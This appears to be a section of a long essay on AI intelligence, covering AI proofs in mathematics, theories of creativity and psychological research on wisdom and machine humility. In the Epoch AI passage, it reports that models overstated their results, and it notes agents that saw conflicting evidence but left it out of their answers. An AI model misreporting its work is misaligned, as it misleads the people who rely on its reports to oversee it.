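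Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses less information when different abilities are correlated, as they are among language models. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study of 29 models on 27 tasks, in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. In another study, of 1,232 models, a single factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance, compared with 35% to 50% in human intelligence tests. One number can therefore rank language models against each other quite well, at least on such tasks, but it is much less useful for ranking a model against a person, whose strengths follow a different pattern. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* commentary, says that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

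Gignac and Szodorai would use the term AGI for the general factor, by analogy with general intelligence in psychology. AGI would then be a pattern of correlations across many systems, so no single model could reach it. It could exist among weak models as well as strong ones, just as psychologists have found a general factor in dogs and orangutans.

### Who is moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but lost that status when computers mastered it. Critics usually reply that the old tests were poor measures of intelligence. Deep Blue won without the general abilities that a person needs to play chess well, which was a good reason to stop using chess as a test of intelligence.

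The reply is most convincing when the criticism came before the success. Block argued in 1981 that passing the Turing test would not prove intelligence, decades before any machine did well at it, so he can't have invented the objection to avoid conceding defeat. Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns, and he has kept to that principle while replacing his tests. A critic who finds fault with a test only after a machine passes it has a weaker case. The fault may still be real, but the critic should say what result would count as success next time.

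Marcus and his co-authors say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that the *Nature* commentary weakens this to success on benchmarks. They are right that olympiad medals alone would not meet the older standard. They also list autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original criteria and fault current models for lacking persistent goals, but the older definition they cite, Legg and Hutter's, allows the environment to supply the goal as a reward.

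The same dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, responded to GPT-6 Astra by posting that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term, but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet he shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. Either man could have applied the published definition to GPT-6 Astra and reported a score for each of the definition's ten abilities.

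## Creativity judged by AI results in mathematics

Eddy Chen and colleagues put revolutionary discoveries at the top of their scale of evidence for general intelligence, and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics. These results are also good test cases for creativity, which the everyday definition adds to the use of resources. A computer can often check a proof, so people can judge its creativity without first arguing about whether it is correct.

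### Products, ideas and makers

Psychologists usually start with what was produced. According to Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger's *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012), the view that creativity requires both originality and effectiveness dates to the 1950s. Both requirements are needed to exclude random typing, which produces text nobody has written before, and routine work such as a correct long division.

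The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Thórisson used the psychological sense when he argued that coping with new situations takes creativity. Solving an open problem in mathematics is creative in the historical sense.

In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea:

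- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things that were impossible before. Non-Euclidean geometry came from dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

Other accounts add a condition on the maker. Geological forces produce diamonds, but nobody calls the forces creative. The philosopher Berys Gaut, in *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), therefore restricts creativity to agents, and excludes success by pure luck or by mechanically trying every option. Runco later came to a similar view, arguing in *AI Can Only Produce Artificial Creativity* (2023) that creativity also requires intention and authenticity, and that AI lacks both.

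### Blind variation and the equal-odds rule

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works somewhat like evolution. A person produces many ideas without reliably knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps and develops the few that do. Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention. The variation can be blind without being random, because a mathematician may try only ideas that look relevant and still be unable to tell which one will work.

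Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the theory, drew a numerical prediction from it called the equal-odds rule:

expected successes = number of attempts × a constant chance of success

A scientist whose papers each have a 5% chance of becoming influential can expect one influential paper from 20 and five from 100. Writing more papers produces more influential ones without improving the average paper. Kilov cites a large 2016 study that found a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

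He suspects that people who make several breakthroughs may simply be lucky. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 207, which helps his case. However, the 2016 study also found lasting differences between scientists in how much impact they got from their ideas. A person's chance of success can stay constant over a career and still differ from other people's.

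### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way of scaling the grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would never exceed n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

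OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had been testing the model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a simplified version of the proof and nine mathematicians' reflections on it.

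Erdős's construction treats each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are √m apart if their difference a + bi satisfies a² + b² = m. There are 8 such differences for m = 5, 16 for m = 5 × 13 and 32 for m = 5 × 13 × 17. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all these distances into unit distances. Each new prime doubles the number of differences, but it is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow too and the gain over 2n is small.

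The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. An algebraic number field extends the ordinary fractions, much as the Gaussian integers extend the whole numbers, and its degree is the number of dimensions needed to describe it. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a fixed prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. In the simplified proof,

usable differences ≥ c^f ÷ h ≥ (c ÷ r²)^f

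- c is the number of choices allowed for each pair of factors, which the mathematician can set as high as necessary.
- h, the class number, measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field.
- r is a constant that limits how fast h can grow. In the worked example it is 510,510.

It is hard to keep r constant as the degree rises, but r is constant for fields in an infinite class field tower, a construction from the 1960s. The proof projects points from a lattice in f complex dimensions onto the plane, which gives at most A^f points and at least about B^f unit distances, where B is larger than A. The exponent log B ÷ log A therefore stays above 1 however large f becomes, which contradicts the conjecture. In the worked example the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since shown that it can exceed 1 by 0.014.

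### What was new in the disproof

Most of the components were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used class field towers to construct codes and to pack spheres, and a 2007 paper on class groups had used a similar counting argument. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane.

Sawin explains why people could easily miss the counterexample. Replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field of the appropriate type in the same method gives exactly Erdős's old result, so the choice of field appears not to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but such attempts take a long time and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such attempts without getting overwhelmed.

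Thomas Bloom lists four things that a mathematician would have had to do: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect something from other number fields, and know enough about class field towers. If one specialist in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The model met all four. It spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, and at one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar says the model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. This is close to the process Campbell described, whether a person or a machine carries it out.

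Timothy Gowers offers a way to measure how much had to be discovered. He and his group rate the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. 2^k is roughly the work of trying every possible hint of that length, so a 10-bit hint saves about 1,000 trials and a 20-bit hint about a million. Gowers suggests three hints for this proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the best construction known, and try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He thinks the hints would be fairly short even if more were needed. By comparison, he thinks a celebrated 2015 proof about the number of different distances between points would have needed many more. He calls this speculation, and adds that a short hint can still be very surprising. He had thought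 about the problem a little himself and never considered disproving the conjecture.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do so. Her argument makes the proof look less difficult, but a proof can be original without being difficult, and deciding to look in an unlikely place is often the creative part. The creative ideal in Sternberg's survey included trying what others think impossible.

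The disproof therefore meets the standard definition and is a clear case of what Boden calls combinational creativity. Whether it is also transformational depends on what the old set of ideas included. The model changed a rule if mathematicians had been working only within constructions from one fixed field, but it explored a neglected region if they had been working with number fields in general. Bloom's assessment suggests something short of a transformation. He thinks the result will bring more number theory into geometry, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

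### The Jacobian counterexample

Two months later an AI system refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) and produces another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points close together go to different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

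On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that breaks this rule:

- first coordinate: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second coordinate: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third coordinate: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

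Finding the map is much harder than checking it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counts 360 coefficients to choose in a general map of this degree, and 1,329 coefficients of the determinant that have to vanish. The mathematician Terence Tao concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was very unlikely to find it. However, a searcher doesn't have to consider every map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen started with a third coordinate that can be factored, x + x²y + x³z, and made the simplest choice at each later step. This left only three unknown numbers, and solving for them gave essentially Alpöge's map. Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, but he already knew that a counterexample existed and that its third coordinate factored. These were valuable hints in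 Gowers's sense, so the reconstruction doesn't show that the original discovery was easy.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The announcement doesn't explain how the model arrived at the map. Abhishek Saha, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought the conjecture was probably the biggest that AI had yet helped to settle. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

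People soon supplied one. Tao multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different roots splits into linear factors L₁, L₂ and L₃, so it equals L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, and L₃ times L₁L₂. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic factors share no root, a small change to the cubic changes each pair in only one way, so the map is one-to-one nearby but three-to-one overall. The construction also needs a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao shows by calculation that such a slice exists, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

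*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds on another explanation, by the mathematician David Speyer. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, three tangents pass through a typical point, and each corresponds to one of the starting points that the map sends to the same place. Gao calls the mechanism "strikingly classical" and extends it to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two.

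The counterexample is historically original and it works, so it is creative by the standard definition. It is harder to classify among Boden's kinds of creativity, because they depend on how the idea arose. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the model combined known ideas or searched a well-chosen family of maps.

A later result shows how much the first hint helped. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the Jacobian result and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one in four variables without further help. After seeing that counterexample, Claude Fable 5 found another in three variables.

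### A shared proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, and it concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude made progress on a related problem. Anthropic calls that result an unintended by-product of the request. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the related problem had needed "a new real idea", and that Claude's paper seemed to provide one.

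In November Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hardest part sets an upper limit on certain sums over primes, in ranges that start at arbitrarily large numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above that limit, so there can be none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so none lie to the left either.

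The contributions overlapped. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and he guided the work towards a comparable setting for the real problem. The proof in that setting relies on theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed chaining them together, with the number of links growing as the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

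The standard definition can be applied to a shared product, since it requires only that the proof be original and effective, but it gives no way to divide the credit. Gowers's hints could help, because one could count what each partner supplied that the other would have needed. Alpöge's choice of setting and Claude's chain might both be long hints in that sense. Nobody has done the calculation, which would require knowing what each could have done alone.

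The Riemann proof also went beyond what the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had thought AI could do. In July he told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because models tended to fill gaps with plausible material. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects gaps, however plausible. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports running it through two independently written checkers, neither of which found an error.

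### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A mathematician who spent a month on each problem would need more than 300 years to try all 4,000.

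This is creativity through volume, as the equal-odds rule describes it. At a 9% success rate, a single attempt will probably fail, but 4,000 attempts produce hundreds of results. The release doesn't test the rule itself, which would require checking whether the chance of success stayed constant across comparable problems. The problems here probably ranged from neglected exercises to questions that many people had tried. OpenAI's figure also combines full solutions with partial progress.

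Selecting correct proofs matters as much as producing many of them. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Wood had already warned in Alon and colleagues that celebrated successes don't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and that it may be easier for a model to produce a convincing argument than a correct one. Without a reliable way to filter out errors, more attempts would also produce more mistakes that people find convincing.

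Gaut's condition against mechanical search does not necessarily exclude this kind of success, because OpenAI had a model try 4,000 different problems rather than 4,000 random answers to one problem. The model had to choose and develop a method within each attempt, and any creative work happened there. A resource-use definition would also count the computation used in the failed attempts, since they were part of the effort that produced the 372 successes.

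### An invention that models missed

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested invention outside mathematics by asking two models to devise a method for training AI that would match a recent human invention they had not seen. Both spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of invention.

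In November, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

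These weaknesses correspond closely to the two halves of Campbell's process. A model that stays with its first attempt produces little variation, and one that ranks its own work above better work selects badly. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of the selecting, but testing an idea for a training method takes a long, noisy experiment, and someone has to judge whether a small improvement is real. Opus 5.5 showed skill at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, but that skill doesn't guarantee an original idea to test.

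The results are also less contradictory than they look. OpenAI's release counted successes among thousands of problems, whereas Epoch AI's October study looked at one invention. A model that succeeds on 9% of open problems would fail on most problems chosen in advance. The two tests also used different models and kinds of work, so they can't be combined into one estimate of how creative AI is.

### Word lists and short stories

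Psychologists more often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people on a short test. Each participant names ten words that are as different as possible, and a computer scores how far apart their meanings are. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the better half of the people averaged higher than any model, and the best tenth averaged higher still.

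The test scores variety within each list, so repeating nearly the same list every time hardly lowers a model's score. About 70% of GPT-4's lists included "microscope", while the most common word among people, "car", made up only 1.4% of their answers.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found a similar pattern when people used AI. They asked 293 people to write very short stories, either alone, with access to one idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9%, and the less creative writers benefited most. However, stories written with access to AI ideas were about 9% to 11% more similar to one another than those written alone.

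*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, covers 28 studies with 8,214 participants. On average, AI and people performed about equally well, differing by 0.05 standard deviations. People who used AI outperformed those who didn't by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. Most of this research used models that were old by December 2026, and tasks such as writing stories and producing word lists are very different from number theory.

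The loss of diversity still matters when creativity depends on making many attempts. Four thousand attempts by one model are not equivalent to attempts by 4,000 mathematicians with different educations, because the model may overlook the same kind of idea each time. In the unit distance problem, though, the mathematicians had thought too much alike. Most of them believed Erdős, and a model that didn't assume he was right added a missing approach. Whether AI makes mathematics more varied will depend on whether people keep trying approaches that the models don't suggest.

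### Intention, judgement and explanation

Neither the standard definition of creativity nor Boden's three kinds excludes machines, and the mathematical results give good reasons to call these systems creative by both. Boden distinguished between whether a computer can produce work that appears creative and whether the computer is really creative. Gaut and Runco have grounds not to call the systems creative even if they accept every proof.

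The strength of those grounds depends on what they require of an agent. Claude's August result was not what Anthropic had asked for, but Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it, so it at least treated an unexpected finding as worth keeping. People also make discoveries while looking for something else, and they get credit for recognising what they have found. If agency means choosing methods, judging results and changing course, these systems show a good deal of it. Runco's authenticity requires something more personal, and a correct proof can't show whether a system has it.

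Choosing the problem is another part of agency. Buzzard told Roytburg that when people try to get machines to ask mathematical questions, the results are "abysmal" because the questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Mathew raised the Jacobian question, and OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems. Gowers expects AI to soon become good at asking questions and building theories. A person who solves problems that others set can still be creative, so this weakness limits the kind of creativity the systems have but doesn't show that they have none.

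Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge. He follows the physicist David Deutsch, for whom a good explanation uses things we don't see to account for what we see, and is hard to change without ruining it. This definition combines resource use with creativity, since the system has to produce new explanations and not just apply old ones. He concludes that many AI systems have high competence but low intelligence.

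His main reason is that a language model's design fixes the set of functions it can represent, and that training and extra thinking only move it around within that set. This isn't enough to establish his conclusion, because a person's brain also has a limited set of possible states, and people create new theories without growing new kinds of neuron. A model can likewise write down a theory that nobody has stated before without any change to its design. To find out whether it does, one has to examine its results case by case.

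The Jacobian counterexample is an example of competence without explanation. Changing one of its coefficients would usually ruin it, so it is hard to vary, but it gives no reason why the determinant stays constant. The tangent picture explains this and lets mathematicians predict what will happen if they change the curve. People did much of this explanatory work, with some help from AI. Gao credits himself with the main idea and Claude with help on the proofs, and Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot. In the unit distance case, the model's own proof explained more, since it showed how number fields create the extra distances. Sawin still simplified the argument by replacing several primes with one.

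The Riemann proof is certain but not yet well understood. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the announcement. Rubinstein has drafted a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen steps, though the Lean proof covers them. Buzzard takes understanding something to mean making it fit in your brain so well that you could reproduce the result from the idea. By that standard, much of the explaining remained to be done, and AI systems were already doing some of it.

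## Wisdom and the proposal to build wise machines

A computer can't check advice about a family quarrel line by line, as it can a proof. The everyday definition of intelligence includes wise as well as creative use of resources, so anyone who applies it to AI needs another way to recognise wisdom. Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom in people since the 1980s.

### Three theories of wisdom

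In the Berlin model, wisdom is expert knowledge of "the fundamental pragmatics of life", which includes how to plan a life, manage it and make sense of it afterwards (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000, *Wisdom*). Study participants think aloud about an invented person's problem, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away.

Raters score the answers from 0 to 7 on five criteria listed in the University of Chicago's *Wisdom in the News*: knowledge of life and human nature, strategies for dealing with life's challenges, understanding that people hold different values, awareness that priorities shift with context, and tolerance of uncertainty. An answer that simply forbids the marriage scores low, while a better one might ask whether the girl is seriously ill or lives where people commonly marry at her age.

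Sternberg's 1998 balance theory focuses more on the purpose of the knowledge. According to the theory, a wise person balances their own interests with those of other people and of society, over the short and long term, and aims at the common good. The theory has no test as well known as the Berlin interview, but a rater could check whose interests an answer takes into account and over how long a period. A clever plan that enriched its author at everyone else's expense would rate poorly, even if it showed deep knowledge of human nature.

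In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their differences. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) presents the resulting consensus model, which also draws on a survey of researchers. The model has two parts, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, and the perspectival kind includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other viewpoints and adapting to context. Moral aspirations include pursuing truth and caring about humanity as a whole.

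Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, measures the reasoning part by asking people to think aloud about letters to an advice column and having raters score what they say. A questionnaire is cheaper. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* describes one with 21 items, such as "Put oneself in the other person's shoes". Scores on it correlated at .48 with the same people's scores two years later, but at only .19 to .39 with other measures of wisdom. Even at .39, two measures share about 15% of their variation, so a person can easily rank high on one and low on the other.

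Different measures of wisdom also give different results about age. Ursula Staudinger found no link between age and wisdom in 1999, Monika Ardelt found in 2003 that older people scored lower, and Grossmann's team found in 2010 that they scored higher. Any judgment about whether an AI is wise will therefore depend heavily on the test used.

### Problems that analysis cannot solve

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, propose to use this research to improve AI. Samuel Johnson is a psychologist at Waterloo, and his co-authors include Grossmann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. They define wisdom by what it does, as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning problems that don't yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. A problem can be intractable in several ways:

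| Kind of problem | Why analysis fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values involved have no common scale | Money against a good relationship with a sister |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants | Having a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Planning an election campaign |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start become large ones | The weather a month from now |
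| Nonstationary | The underlying process keeps changing | Investing on the basis of last decade's prices |
| Out of distribution | The situation is far outside past experience | A patient with symptoms the doctor has never seen |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take too long | Perfect play in chess |

Extra computing helps with some of these problems much more than with others. For example, chess could be solved with enough computing power, but no amount would determine how much money a sister is worth. A definition of intelligence based only on the efficient use of computation therefore misses much of what wisdom is supposed to contribute.

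The definition is too broad. Deep Blue handled chess, a computationally explosive problem, very well, but nobody calls it wise. Johnson and colleagues partly address this by reserving perspectival metacognition for problems that involve values and several partly incompatible standpoints. This narrower version is closer to how people ordinarily use the word, since the laypeople in Sternberg's survey associated wisdom with listening to others, considering advice and being fair.

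### The cardiologist and her junior colleague

The proposal depends on a distinction between two levels of strategy. Object-level strategies produce possible answers to a problem. They include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case", stories about what is causing what, and formal procedures such as a medical risk score. They often conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking inputs, resolving conflicts and monitoring outcomes.

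Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who notices that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. This means her usual methods lack an input, so she seeks it from a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

If his opinion differs from hers, Daphne has two reasonable rules that conflict, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". To choose between them, she considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant. She decides that nothing does, and adopts his view.

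Monitoring outcomes means checking whether the chosen strategy has produced a sensible result. The article's example is a mother who normally tells her quarrelling children to compromise, but would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Similarly, Daphne should think again if her colleague's view implied a treatment that would plainly harm the patient.

All three jobs use resources. A consultation takes two doctors' time and delays treatment, so Daphne would be wasteful if she asked for help with every patient, however humble she was. Part of her skill is judging when more information is worth the time and delay. Resource-rational analysis expresses the same trade-off by subtracting a penalty for the resources used in thinking. On this account, "wisely" in a resource-use definition requires an agent to know when its usual methods have stopped working, which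 is more specific than a general approval of good behaviour.

### The case that AI is weak at this

Johnson and colleagues consider perspectival metacognition the weakest part of current AI. They grant that language models have some basic metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they struggle to judge their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Their explanations of their reasoning often don't match what produced the answer.

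The studies cited for these weaknesses date from 2024 and 2025, so they cover models several generations older than those of December 2026. They mostly concern whether a model can accurately assess its own knowledge, which is one part of perspectival metacognition. They provide little evidence about whether a model can balance the interests of two people in a dispute.

They also suggest that the design of language models may make reflection hard, because a model's later layers don't send signals back to earlier ones as it produces each piece of text. Training might not fix this, they say, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". The argument is weaker for reasoning models, because everything such a model writes becomes input for its next step, so it can write down a doubt, read it and change course. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

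Johnson and colleagues point out that developers usually train models by rewarding their output and not the reasoning behind it, so a model may please a judge for the wrong reasons. They propose first teaching the model to recognise when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, then teaching it to carry the strategy out. Another option is to ask the model for both a strategy and an answer, and reward only the right combination. They also suggest changes to the system around the model, including checkpoints where it must assess its own uncertainty, separate programs that audit its reasoning, and debates between several models.

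The proposed tests of machine wisdom would use new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists give to people, since the originals are probably in the training data. Raters would score the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Some dilemmas should be ones an AI agent could face itself, such as whether to carry out a morally questionable request.

Other language models could do the rating if their scores agree with those of people. *Chrysalis* (2025), a study of learning with AI, used GPT-4o to look for intellectual humility in participants' messages, and cites earlier work in which GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones more than 80% of the time. That agreement is less impressive if humble messages are rare. GPT-4o found humility in about 24% of messages when an AI tutored the participants and about 10% when they taught the AI, so a rule that always answered "not humble" would have matched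 its labels about 76% and 90% of the time.

### Tests of whether models notice and admit doubt

The most detailed recent test gave AI agents evidence that contradicted what they believed. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested five combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. They first asked each model questions without any tools, to find out what it confidently believed. Then they chose tasks in which the evidence would conflict with a belief, including research questions that took many searches. Three measures covered what happened next:

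- Identify measures how well the agent's recognition of a conflict, before its final answer, separated the tasks that contained one from those that didn't.
- Solve is the share of recognised conflicts after which the agent took a new step to investigate and then finished properly.
- Escalate is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent admitted that it was unsure.

GPT-5 rated the records, and two models from other companies also rated them and mostly agreed. Three people labelled a sample of 50 passages for Identify and 50 final answers for Escalate. They agreed with one another on 76% of the passages and 85.3% of the answers, so even people often differ about whether an agent has noticed a problem.

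Agents often noticed a conflict but left it out of the answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 90% on Identify in a set of difficult web searches, yet its wrong answers often contained no warning. Across combinations of agents and tasks, the estimated Escalate rate fell from about 38% where accuracy was lowest to under 10% where it was highest. Because the tasks differed as well as the agents, this doesn't prove that making a model more accurate lowers its Escalate rate.

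Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. On one set of research questions, the share of wrong answers that admitted doubt rose sharply:

| Agent and model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

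This counts against the squirrel argument, at least as it applies to admitting doubt. These models already had the ability, and a short instruction was enough to make them use it. Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks discourage admitting doubt, because a confident guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does.

The instruction did not clearly make the agents wiser, though. GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Escalate also covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%, even though users couldn't tell from the warnings which answers to doubt.

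Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) found this same problem in an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about images, always with "None of the above" as an option. When that was the right answer, even the strongest models chose it only about half the time, and people did considerably better. Prompts that urged caution made the models choose it more often but didn't make them better at telling when it was right.

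Declining to answer and judging one's answers well may be separate skills. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training data ended, and obscure but real facts. They measured restraint (holding back when there is no basis for an answer) and calibration (being confident to the right degree when answering). The models differed widely, and those with more restraint were not reliably better calibrated. The study covered only a small number of models, so a test of more models might find a connection.

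All these tests concern knowledge more than people, but *PerSo* (2026) comes closer to testing perspective-taking. It used real arguments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and asked models and people to infer the participants' beliefs, intentions and emotions. The best human outperformed the best model on all three, and emotions were the hardest to infer for both models and people. In a separate task that measured persuasion, the best model slightly outperformed the best human.

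### Advice that sounds wise

People who judge AI advice tend to be more impressed by it. In 2024, Grossmann tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus for a BBC article, Robson's *Dear AI*, using letters from an advice column. One came from a newly married woman whose husband insisted they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest conversation, a compromise and perhaps counselling. Grossmann's research assistants gave it two points out of three for recognising that things could change, for seeking compromise and for predicting how the conflict might end. They gave it none for intellectual humility or for considering different perspectives. Grossmann thought the systems did better than people on several dimensions but not on humility, and warned that the exercise was "quick and dirty".

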